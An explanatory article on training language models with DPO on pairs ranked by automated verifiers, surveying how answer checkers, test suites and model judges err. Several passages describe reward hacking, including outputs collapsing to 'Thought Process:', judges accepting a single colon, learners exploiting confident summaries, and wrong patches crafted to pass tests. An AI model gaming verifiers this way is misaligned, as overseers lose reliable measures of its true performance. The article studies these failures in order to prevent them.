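# Training a Language Model on Its Own Answers as Ranked by an Automated Verifier, and How the Verifier's Errors Build Up

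## The learner, the verifier and preference pairs

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further on comparisons between answers. For several years, people supplied most of these comparisons by reading two answers to the same question and marking the one they preferred. In an automated version, the model writes several answers to a question, a program or a second model scores them, and a high-scoring answer and a low-scoring one become a training example. Training makes answers like the first more likely and answers like the second less likely, and the updated model then writes the next batch.

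The *learner* is the model being trained, and the *verifier* is the program or model that scores the learner's answers. A *round* is one pass of sampling, scoring, pairing and updating. In the simplest arrangement, the verifier is *frozen*, meaning its weights and instructions stay the same while the learner changes. A frozen verifier can therefore repeat the same mistakes in every round.

### From probabilities to pairs

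A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the tokens before it (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. Long answers have very small probabilities (500 tokens at 0.9 each give about 10⁻²³), so training code adds the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. Training changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine these probabilities, and so changes which answers the model tends to write.

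The model produces an answer by drawing one token at a time according to the probabilities. Drawing again from the same question usually gives a different answer. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. Near zero, the model almost always takes the most likely token, and higher values raise the chance of drawing unlikely ones. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the common range for methods that sample many answers and keep the best, with 10 to 30 or more answers per question.

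A *preference pair* consists of two answers to one question, one marked *chosen* and the other *rejected*. Suppose the question asks for the sum of the primes below 20, and the learner gives 77 in one sampled answer and 76 in another. The verifier accepts the first and rejects the second, which makes them a pair. Pairs become harder to form as the learner improves, because each pair needs a rejected answer and the learner gives fewer wrong ones. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) sampled 30 answers to each training problem at temperature 0.8 in the first two rounds, then raised the temperature to 1.3 to try to get enough wrong answers.

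### Three kinds of verifier

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) sort verifiers by what they compare an answer with. An *answer checker* extracts the final result from the text and compares it with a stored one. In Lambert's version of the primes example, the learner puts its result in a marked box, a short pattern-matching rule extracts it, and the score is 1 if the result equals 77 and 0 otherwise. A *test suite* runs the learner's code. Lambert's sample suite for a Fibonacci function checks the values at 0, 1 and 10 and gives a score of 1 if all three are correct. A function that looked up those three values in a table and returned wrong values for all other inputs would also score 1. A *model acting as judge* is a language model that reads the answer and returns a verdict. It may have a reference answer, or only a written instruction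 or a rubric, which is a list of criteria for that question.

How much a verifier has to work out depends on whether it has a trusted answer. With an answer key, it only has to check whether two expressions mean the same thing, because someone has already solved the problem, though perhaps incorrectly. Test suites are similar, since someone worked out the expected outputs in advance. A judge without a key has to work out whether the answer is correct. It can fail on the same hard problems as the learner, and on those it may have little to go on except how the answer reads. Pang and colleagues used problems that came with answers for roughly this reason, since getting a language model to verify reasoning was known to be difficult.

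However, much of what people want from a model has no answer key. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to plan a museum exhibit. One item requires exactly five artifacts, which a program could come close to checking. Another requires the response to convey intrigue and mystery, which is a matter of opinion, whether a person or a model judges it. Developers have tried other substitutes for a key. Gupta and Joshi mention rewards based on majority vote, where an answer counts as right if most of the learner's own samples agree with it.

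### The DPO loss

Once the pairs exist, something has to turn them into a change of weights. The usual tool is *direct preference optimization*, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For one pair, the DPO loss is

L = −log σ( β · log( π(c | x) / π_ref(c | x) ) − β · log( π(r | x) / π_ref(r | x) ) )

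and training minimizes its average over all the pairs. Here x is the question, c the chosen answer and r the rejected one. π(c | x) is the probability that the learner, as it currently stands, gives to the chosen answer. π_ref(c | x) is the probability that the *reference model* gives to the same answer; the reference model is a fixed copy of the learner, normally from just before this training began. The logarithms are natural ones. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. β is a positive number that the developer picks.

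Each logarithm measures how much the learner's probability of giving one answer has changed since the start of training. If the learner is now a hundred times as likely as the reference model to give the chosen answer, the first logarithm is about 4.6. For a 500-token answer, that is a small change, averaging under one per cent per token. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, and it falls as the first rises relative to the second. It can therefore fall even while both answers become less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

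The loss therefore measures how far the learner's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. If it compared raw probabilities instead, a short, bland answer might look preferred merely because such answers are probable to begin with. The parameter β sets how far the learner must move before the loss becomes small. At the start the learner and the reference are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose the learner then makes the chosen answer 100 times more likely and the rejected one 100 times less likely. With β at 0.5, the loss drops to about 0.01, and the learner has almost nothing left to gain from this pair. With β at 0.1, the loss is still about 0.34, so training continues to push the two probabilities apart. A smaller β thus lets the learner move further from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarizing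 forum posts. Pang and colleagues tried four values between 0.05 and 1 and chose 0.1 for their school mathematics problems.

In the formula, c is the answer the verifier scored higher, whether or not it is correct. The formula also leaves out the difference between the two scores, so a pair with nearly equal scores counts as much as a pair with very different ones.

Unlike DPO, reinforcement learning uses the score itself, and much of the evidence on verifier errors comes from reinforcement learning. The learner answers, the verifier scores, and the update raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to how its score compares with a baseline. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used recipe, the baseline is the average score of the answers sampled for the same question. Many versions also subtract a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the reference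 model. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this penalized objective, so in theory the two methods aim at the same kind of optimum, in which each answer's probability is its reference probability multiplied by e raised to the power score/β, rescaled so that the total is one. With β at 0.1, a one-point advantage in score multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 22,000; with β at 0.5, by about 7. In practice, the main difference is that plain DPO trains on a fixed batch of pairs, while reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the learner as it changes. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that DPO on continually fresh samples performed about as well as GRPO, that both clearly beat DPO on a fixed batch, and that DPO with only occasional refreshing came close to the other two. It is therefore reasonable to apply results from one method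 to the other, but with some caution, because the paper compared how well the learners performed, not how wrong scores affected them.

### Where the method came from

Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, while one by a strong model costs less than a cent. In *Constitutional AI*, an influential early attempt to replace human comparisons, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They showed a language model two answers to a provocative prompt, along with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and asked which answer was better by that principle. This produced 182,831 comparisons, which they combined with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They used the combined data to train a preference model, a network that gives any answer a score,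 and then trained the assistant on those scores by reinforcement learning.

The following year, DPO removed the separate preference model and the reinforcement learning. Most of its first tests used human preferences, but one used an automated ranking. Rafailov and colleagues had a small model write four continuations for each of 25,000 film review openings, ranked them with a sentiment classifier, and trained on the six pairs from each set of four. They treated the classifier as the ground truth, so the verifier was correct by definition in that experiment. They left open the question of how learners trained with DPO might over-optimize a faulty signal.

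Several groups repeated this process over multiple rounds in 2023 and 2024. In one such effort, Self-Rewarding Language Models, the learner also does the judging. Pang and colleagues ran four rounds on about 7,500 school mathematics problems, with an exact match against the known answer as the verifier and the previous round's model as the reference. They also added a term to the loss that directly rewards raising the chosen answer's probability. Accuracy on test problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, then 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. Doubling the number of pairs in a single round gave only 74.8%, so the second round's gain came mostly from updating the learner and sampling again rather than from the extra data. This is good evidence that repeated preference training works when the verifier has an answer key, but not much evidence about whether it works without one.

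### Names for what goes wrong

A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon. A *false negative* is a right answer that the verifier rejects, as when a checker that compares characters rejects "0.5" because its stored answer is "1/2". Either error can be *random*, unrelated to what the answer looks like, or *systematic*, tied to some feature that the learner can produce or avoid. Accepting a single colon is a systematic error that a learner could discover. Automated judges may be especially prone to systematic errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, and AI preference data the reverse.

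The *true score* is performance on the intended goal, measured independently of the training verifier. For a mathematics model, it might be accuracy, as marked by a mathematician, on a few hundred held-out problems (ones not used in sampling, labelling or training). *Reward hacking* means raising the verifier score in ways that do not serve the goal. In an early case, Bai and colleagues trained too long, and their assistant began answering most hostile prompts by telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared for". *Model drift* is movement of the learner's behaviour away from the goal during training. For example, the same assistants could also become overly harsh towards people who sent harmful requests. *Collapse* is a large loss of true score or of variety in the answers, often while the verifier's score still rises. In a reinforcement-learning run by Zhao and colleagues that Gupta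 and Joshi describe, 94% of the learner's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept.

### The verifier as a stand-in

A careful enough verifier might make these terms unnecessary for some narrow tasks, but a verifier measures something that a program or a model can measure easily, and this is usually only correlated with the developer's goal. A developer may want a learner that reasons soundly about numbers, while the answer checker checks only the number in the box. A derivation with two mistakes that cancel out still arrives at 77 and scores 1. As Gupta and Joshi point out, whether that counts as a false positive depends on whether the developer wanted right answers or valid reasoning. The checker's code is the same in both cases. Even software that verifies formal proofs, which is about as strict as verifiers get, certifies only that a proof establishes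 the statement as written. Someone still has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended problem.

Before training, the stand-in and the goal may agree on nearly every answer the learner writes. Training then favours answers that score well on the stand-in, including those on which the two disagree. Lambert separates this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones by the same measure. Here the learner's verifier score can rise even on new questions while its true score falls. Testing on held-out questions will therefore not expose the problem if the same verifier marks the answers.

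## One round of training, step by step

*When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (Lin, 2026) describes a nearly minimal version of the loop, with a frozen verifier and no filter on the pairs. Most other versions add a filter or change a setting. With the common additions, a round has seven steps.

1. Sample K answers. The learner receives a question and writes K answers to it. The designer chooses K, the temperature and the questions, which may be the same in every round.
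2. Score each answer. The verifier receives the question, one answer and any answer key or records available to it, and returns a number. The designer chooses the verifier and how many times to run it on each answer.
3. Form a pair. Out of the K scored answers, the top scorer becomes the chosen answer and the bottom scorer the rejected one. The designer can pick a different pairing rule, or take several pairs per question.
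4. Drop near-ties. The gap between the two scores is the score margin. A pair goes forward only if its margin reaches a threshold, which the designer sets.
5. Store the rest. The surviving pairs go into the training set without their scores, since the DPO loss has no place for them. The designer decides whether pairs from earlier rounds stay in the set.
6. Update with DPO. The pairs, the learner and the reference model go in, and a learner with new weights comes out. The designer sets β and the learning rate, and decides which copy of the model serves as the reference.
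7. Sample again. The updated learner goes back to step 1 and the verifier stays as it was. The designer decides how many rounds to run.

### Choosing the settings

Published values of K vary. Lin used 4 and Pang and colleagues used 30, while Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, describe 5 as enough for significant gains. K limits how good the pairs can be, because if all K answers are wrong, even a perfect verifier cannot choose a correct one. But raising K takes more processing time. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) raised K from 2 to 16 with an eight-billion-parameter learner on mathematics problems. The number of usable pairs tripled, from 5,246 to 16,241, and the processing time per question rose fivefold, but accuracy did not improve. They attribute this to the extra verifier errors that occur with a large K.

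Designers can also use more computation for scoring. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used 16 verifier passes on each of eight answers. Averaging many passes reduces random error, but a verifier that overrates a certain phrase will probably do so in all 16. The paper also varied the number of pairs from 5,000 to 40,000 and found that accuracy kept rising, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

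Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest is a convention, and probably not the best rule in every case. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen answer matters most, and cites earlier experiments in which a randomly picked rejected answer did about as well as the worst one. Xiao and colleagues found that the rejected answer could matter too. They drew 200 answers to each prompt and got better results when the rejected answer scored about two standard deviations below the mean than when it was the lowest-scoring answer. For one learner the difference was about three percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following. They also found that the lowest of five answers approximates that point well, so using the lowest-scoring answer should do little harm when K is 4 or 5.

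Their experiments also support dropping near-ties. The same learner won 34.6% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 when the chosen answer was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected answer was only one above. It won 48.2% when the rejected answer was two below the mean. *G-Zero* (2026) instead discards pairs with very large gaps, partly on the grounds that they are too easy to teach the learner much.

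A wide margin is weak evidence that the chosen answer is right. Suppose the verifier gives four answers estimated probabilities of being correct of 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05. The margin between the highest and lowest is 0.40, which would pass most thresholds, yet the verifier rates even the best answer as more likely wrong than right. Lin tested the filter on MMMU, a set of image-based questions from many academic subjects. Keeping only the 40% of pairs with the widest margins lowered *chosen-answer precision*, the share of chosen answers that are correct, from 52% to 47%.

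Methods also differ in what they carry over between rounds. Pang and colleagues take a new reference model at the start of every round and discard the old pairs. *SVSR* (2026), a method for reasoning about images, keeps the original fine-tuned model as the reference throughout and stores pairs in a limited-size buffer, which can drop the oldest first. A buffer gives the learner more data per update, but the learner may train on a wrong pair more than once. Most designs continue from the latest weights, though *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) also tried restarting from the original model in each round.

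### The loss on one pair

Suppose K is 4, the verifier's scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and the designer sets the margin threshold at 0.2. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer becomes the rejected one. Their margin is 0.8, which is above the threshold, so the pair stays in the training set. The two middle answers are discarded.

With β = 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.1 × Δ), where Δ is the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's. At the first update the learner equals the reference, so Δ is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. When Δ reaches 5, the loss is −log σ(0.5) = −log 0.622, or 0.474, and the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one are e⁵, or about 148, times what they were at the start.

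A Δ of 5 can arise in different ways. The chosen answer might have become 12 times as likely and the rejected one a twelfth as likely. Or both might have become less likely, with the chosen answer dropping to about a third of its old probability and the rejected one to about a four-hundredth.

Suppose the verifier is mistaken, and the answer it scored 0.9 is wrong while the one it scored 0.6 is right. The numbers above don't change, so the update still pushes up the probability of the wrong answer. The right answer gets no upward push because it wasn't in a pair. If the right answer is instead the one scored 0.1, the pair is a *preference reversal*, in which a wrong answer is chosen over a right one, and the update pushes the model toward the wrong answer and away from the right one.

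### Evidence from mathematics

Pang and colleagues steadily raised a learner's accuracy on school mathematics in their 2024 experiments. They took 10 pairs per problem, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs in each round. They also added the human-written solution to each problem's pool of right answers, so that problems the learner never solved could still yield pairs.

The extra term in the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the chosen answer divided by its length, mattered most. Training on the first round's pairs scored 61.8% with plain DPO and 73.1% with the extra term. Fine-tuning on the human-written solutions scored 63.5%. The chosen answers became less likely during plain DPO, as in the second case of the worked example, but more likely with the extra term. On harder competition problems, accuracy was 12.5% before training and 12.4% after plain DPO. With the extra term, it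 reached 17.7% after one round and 20.8% after three.

The rejected answers also contributed. Fine-tuning on right answers alone gave 65.2% and made both right and wrong answers more likely, presumably because they share so much text. The extra term mattered less on multiple-choice science questions, where plain DPO reached 82.8% and the modified version 84.8%. Pang and colleagues ran each experiment only once because training a 70-billion-parameter model is expensive. The lack of repeat runs is a reason to distrust the half-point gain in their fourth round on school mathematics, but little reason to doubt the 11-point gap between the two losses.

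The multiple-choice questions also had a weakness as training data. A model that guesses among four options gets a quarter of the questions right, and the verifier accepts whatever reasoning came before a correct guess. Accuracy still rose from 77.8% to 86.7% over three rounds. *Stabilizing Iterative Self-Training with Verified Reasoning via Symbolic Recursive Self-Alignment* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether checking the reasoning as well would help. Most of this evidence comes from fine-tuning only on accepted answers, so it is more relevant to the verifier than to DPO.

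Zhang's learner was a four-billion-parameter reasoning model, which wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 problems from GSM8K, the school mathematics set that Pang and colleagues used. The strictest verifier made four checks. The final answer had to match the key. A program recomputed every sum it could find in the text, and at least 80% had to be right. A named quantity could not change sharply between distant steps, and values had to make sense for the problem, with no negative numbers of people, for example. Other versions accepted any solution with the right final answer, any solution that agreed with the most common answer among the eight, or one solution per problem at random. These are the accuracies, in per cent, on 1,319 test problems:

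| What the verifier required | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.5 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 78.1 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Most common answer | 80.5 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 86.1 | 85.7 | 85.1 |
| Right answer | 80.5 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Right answer and sound reasoning | 80.5 | 84.2 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 89.5 | 91.0 |
| The same, with DPO | 80.5 | 84.5 | 87.1 | 88.9 | 90.1 | 91.2 |

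In the first round, the stricter verifier offered no advantage. By the fifth, it was about five points ahead of the answer key alone, well above the one to two points of run-to-run variation in Zhang's measurements. The benefit carried over to competition problems not used in training. Accuracy on those problems rose from 45.5% to 51.2% with the verifier, compared with 46.2% with the answer key alone. Without a verifier, the learner's solutions to the same problem became much more alike, with a measure of their overlap doubling from 0.32 to 0.64.

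The strict verifier rejected about a third of the solutions with the right final answer. Zhang calls these lucky guesses, but some were probably sound. For example, a sound solution could fail the consistency check because it used the word "total" for two different totals. The arithmetic check errs by being too lenient. About a fifth of the solutions with the right final answer contained no sum that the program could read, and those passed automatically.

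The last row of the table is weak evidence for DPO. Zhang built 4,426 pairs in which both solutions had the right final answer but only the chosen one passed the other checks. The final training loss was 0.684, barely below the starting value of 0.693. If Δ were the same for every pair, it would be about 0.2, compared with 5 in the worked example. The gain over fine-tuning was 0.2 points, or about three test problems.

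### Two medical versions

Scan reports and hospital summaries have no single final answer to match, so the two projects below had to base their verifiers on something else. Both trained with DPO and ran the loop only once.

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LoV3D*, trained a model to read brain scans and report signs of Alzheimer's disease. The learner fills in a form with a severity label for each brain region, the change since the last scan and a diagnosis, then writes a summary. The verifier is a program that compares the region labels with volume measurements that standard software takes from the same scan. The learner never receives these measurements. The program also checks that the parts of the form agree with one another. A label close to the boundary between two severity levels earns partial credit, because a tiny difference in measurement could change which level is correct.

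Jiang and colleagues used the same settings as the worked example, with four answers, the best paired against the worst, and β at 0.1. They added one safeguard. When even the best answer scored below a set threshold, they used a reference answer as the chosen one, so that the learner wouldn't be trained to imitate the best of four poor reports. On 479 test scans, the rate at which the learner called normal tissue severely abnormal fell from 4.1% to 2.2%. Diagnostic accuracy rose only slightly, from 93.3% to 93.7%, a difference of about two scans. The wording of the summaries became much closer to that of the reference texts, but training on reference answers would tend to cause that by itself.

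*Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) used a much less reliable verifier. The learner summarizes a patient's hospital stay. The verifier, a second language model, splits each summary into claims, looks up passages in the patient's records, and labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed. About 71% of the claims it marked as contradicted were not contradicted by the records, even counting only its more confident flags.

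They dealt with this by comparing whole summaries. Each supported claim added 1 point to a summary's score and each contradicted claim subtracted 3, with smaller adjustments for length and repetition. From eight summaries per prompt, they kept a pair only if the scores differed by at least 2 and the claim counts by at most 6. Without the second rule, a summary could win by leaving things out. The chosen summary also had to be nearly free of flagged claims, and the rejected one had to contain at least one confident flag. Of 2,160 prompts, 1,513 yielded a pair. On average, the rejected summary had 4.8 claims marked as contradicted and the chosen one had 0.5. Many of those marks were wrong, but a difference of four is less likely to arise by chance than a difference of one.

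On 20 held-out patients, the share of contradicted claims fell from 10.7% to 1.9% as measured by the verifier that had built the training pairs, and from 11.6% to 6.4% as measured by GPT-4o, which was not used in training. The verifier and GPT-4o worked from different evidence, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a larger gain on the verifier would be expected if the model had partly adapted to the verifier's errors. The improvement was still real, since two researchers who did not know which model had written which summary preferred the trained model's for accuracy in 56 of 100 judgements and the original's in 18. As measured by GPT-4o, the rate was 10.2% after training on randomly chosen pairs from the same pool and 7.4% after a matching run with verifier-built pairs. On 1,000 patients from a later dataset, the gain shrank to about one percentage point.

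### What each verifier has to go on

The verifiers in these studies differ in what they receive besides the learner's answer, and this largely determines which mistakes they can catch.

| Study | What the verifier receives | What can slip past it |
|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | The known final answer | Bad reasoning that ends in the right place |
| Zhang | The known final answer, and sums it can recompute | Sums written out in words; a faulty method with correct arithmetic |
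| Jiang and colleagues | Measurements from the scan, and the clinical diagnosis | Errors in the measurements; remarks that no field of the form covers |
| Liu and colleagues | Passages found in the patient's records | Important facts that the summary omits |
| Lin | The question and the image | Mistakes the verifier would make itself |

Lin's verifier is the only one in the table with no key, measurement or record to check against. It was a much stronger model than the learner (Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring a four-billion-parameter model), which was enough to improve the learner on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about images. After one pass of DPO, accuracy on 300 held-out questions rose from 65% to 73%, or 24 more correct answers. With the same learner and verifier, accuracy on held-out MMMU questions fell from 51.4% to 50.6%. A drop this small means little by itself, but Lin tried six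 combinations of learner and verifier on MMMU, and accuracy fell in four of them.

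## What errors verifiers make

Whether a verifier mostly accepts wrong answers or mostly rejects right ones depends mainly on what it checks and who built it. Researchers usually measure both errors by running the verifier on a fixed set of labeled answers, without training a model. These tests show large differences between kinds of verifier, but they can overstate how reliable a verifier will be on answers from a model in training.

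### Answer checkers

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran three popular answer checkers on a strong model's solutions to problems from four mathematics training sets. GPT-4o judged which answers were right, and its labels closely matched human judgement on 1,000 examples. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but they accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, 78% on a harder set, and under 60% on general science questions. The checkers compare expressions by hand-written rules, so they miss matches that depend on context, such as 0.5π and 90° for an angle, or "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

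*TinyV* (2025) audited answers that such checkers had rejected and found that false negatives came mainly from differences in language, format and notation. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected answers were right. This is the share of rejections that were mistaken, which can be much higher than the share of right answers that were rejected. For example, if a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and a checker rejects 5% of the right answers along with all 100 wrong ones, then 45 of its 145 rejections are mistaken, or 31%.

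Developers could fix many of these errors by changing settings. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which Xin tested four configurations of common checkers on the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the stored ones. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these answers. Spaces and punctuation caused most of one configuration's failures.

Answer checkers sometimes accept wrong answers. Xin found one that accepted answers off by one whenever the stored answer was 10,000 or more, probably because it tolerated small relative errors. Checkers can also reject correct answers. When Zhu and Kang collected a model's apparently wrong answers to use as deliberately bad labels, 16.4% were actually correct and had been marked wrong because the answer key was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

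### Test suites

Test suites mostly err in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs. HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks with a few tests each. Gupta and Joshi report that using 80 times as many tests lowered models' measured success rates by up to 19.3 to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts counted. On MBPP, a similar set, the original tests accepted 15.3% of samples that a longer suite rejected. Only about half of those samples were wrong, so the longer suite also rejected correct programs.

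Larger software tasks have the same weakness. Rajan used an automated attacker to search for known-incorrect patches that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports. The attacker found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt and for 28.5% with repeated attempts. These figures measure how many test suites were found to accept a wrong patch, not how often an ordinary wrong patch passes.

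How well added tests repair a test suite depends on who writes them. When a language model wrote tests to repair the suites in Rajan's audit, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the reference patch.

### Model judges

Cai and colleagues tested an answer checker and a language-model judge on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table shows their results with others that Gupta and Joshi compiled.

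| Verifier | What it judged | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language-model judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Weak judge with a rubric | Medical responses | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak judge with a rubric | Science responses | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a scoring model | Right answers and artificially corrupted ones | 2.0% | 39.2% |

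The rubric judge was scored against a panel of stronger models' opinions on whether each response met the criterion, so its true error rates could differ. The last row is the exception to the general lean towards accepting answers. The researchers made the wrong answers in that row by altering right ones, and these may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

Larger judges are not reliably better at rejecting responses with no real content. Huang and colleagues found that judges that write out their reasoning were easily fooled by such responses, while judges trained to output a verdict directly were much more resistant.

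A developer can combine an answer checker with a model judge by sending the judge only the answers the checker rejects, because checkers rarely accept wrong answers and judges can recognize unusual formats. Huang and colleagues tested judges on a set of rejected answers, about 17% of which were right. A general seven-billion-parameter model recovered 51% of the right answers, and 84% of the answers it accepted were right. A smaller model trained for verification recovered 86%, and 90% of the answers it accepted were right. In a full test with a small general model as the judge, the combination accepted about three percentage points more of the right answers than the checker alone, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were still right.

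### Random and systematic errors

Two verifiers with the same error rates can give a model very different incentives. Suppose both accept 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, scoring 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. If one errs at random, a wrong answer scores 0.2 on average however the model words it, so the model can raise its score only by being right more often.

The second judge accepts every wrong answer that ends with a confident summary and rejects all other wrong answers. A fifth of the learner's wrong answers end that way, so a test before training gives the same false-positive rate of 20%. But a wrong answer with such a summary scores 1, while a right answer scores 0.9 on average. If training makes these summaries more common, the false-positive rate climbs towards 100%, although the judge has not changed. Training can teach a learner to exploit this kind of error only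 if the feature that triggers it sometimes appears in the learner's samples.

Random errors still produce wrong pairs, but they don't consistently favour one kind of wrong answer. They mainly narrow the gap between the average scores of right and wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi give this gap as 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. If the errors in the MATH-500 figures are treated as random, the gap is about 0.90 for the answer checker and 0.50 for the judge.

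Some errors follow a pattern that the learner can't exploit. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) showed judges pairs of answers in both orders, and 55.4% of the verdicts reversed when the order changed. The judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time. If the training code shuffles the order, the learner can't control which answer comes first, so this bias acts like random error. Asking for a verdict in both orders and counting a reversal as a tie removes the bias, but it also discards any real preference on those pairs.

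### Harder questions and stronger models

A judge's acceptances are less reliable on questions that the learner usually gets wrong. If the MATH-500 judge's error rates stay fixed, 91% of the answers it accepts will be right when 80% of the learner's answers are right, but only 38% will be right when 20% of the learner's answers are.

Error rates also change with the difficulty of the question. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models answer questions from 12 benchmarks and judge one another's answers without an answer key. They defined a question's difficulty by how often the models solved it. According to Gupta and Joshi, false negatives rose from 0.6% of right answers on the easiest quarter of questions to 49.0% on the hardest. The share of wrong answers that judges caught showed no clear trend, except that two reasoning models caught more on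 easier questions.

Much of this pattern arises because judges often solve the question themselves and compare their answer with the one they are grading. In 39.1% of the false negatives on hard questions, the judge's own solution contained a mistake. On multiple-choice questions, this method can do worse than guessing. For example, if there are three options and the judge always picks a wrong one, it rejects every right answer and accepts any wrong answer that matches its own.

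This matters for preference training because easy questions stop yielding pairs as the learner improves, so the remaining pairs come increasingly from hard ones.

Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics answers, it correctly rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much better problem solver. Zhou and colleagues compared the models on questions that all of them sometimes got wrong, so the drop was not just due to different questions. Weak models more often contradicted themselves, made arithmetic errors or gave no final answer. Strong models might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so a judge would see few obvious signs of error.

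That comparison probably overstates the effect of strength, because the judge and the stronger model both belong to the Qwen family. But the pattern held for nearly all the judges, including ones from other families. A better judge did not solve the problem, since GPT-4o's advantage over a seven-billion-parameter judge shrank as the answering model got stronger. Huang and colleagues found that answer checkers also rejected more right answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to match by rule.

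All these comparisons involve different models, not one learner at different stages of training. A frozen judge would probably also catch fewer of a learner's mistakes as the learner improved, but Gupta and Joshi found no direct measurement of this in reinforcement learning.

### Judges that share mistakes

A developer without human labels might test a verifier by checking whether other judges agree with it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how informative such agreement is. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The study treated the most common label among 100 human annotators as correct.

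The judges tended to be wrong on the same items. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then k judges carry as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones. φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges reached 72.0% accuracy by majority vote, almost the same as its best member at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine gave the same label on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

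Some of the items were ambiguous even to people, which may explain part of the overlap. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. They were worth 1.99 on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses, much as it would when building preference pairs. The panel scored 92.7% there and the best single judge scored 95.5%, but a developer would need trusted labels to know which judge was best.

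Using judges from different companies didn't help much, because judges from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than judges from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Weighting the votes also helped little, since the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

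### Judging related models

Developers often choose a learner and a verifier from the same model family, and sometimes use one model for both. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied the effects in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 models and nine benchmarks with known answers. Verifiers more often accepted wrong answers from their own model or family, and this tendency was stronger in verifiers that were better at solving the problems themselves. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from models in other families when those models' solutions resembled the verifier's.

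One study measured a judge's usefulness by its gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the answering model's accuracy. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers a judge accepts are right, the gain is 15 points. Gains were largest when the judge came from a different model family than the answering model and smallest when a model judged its own answers. Reasoning training made two families of Qwen models worse at catching their own mistakes but better at judging other families' answers.

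This result could arise without favouritism, because a model that checks its own answer by solving the problem again will often repeat the mistake. The result is also compatible with Kohli's finding that family matters little, because Kohli compared judges on text that none of them had written.

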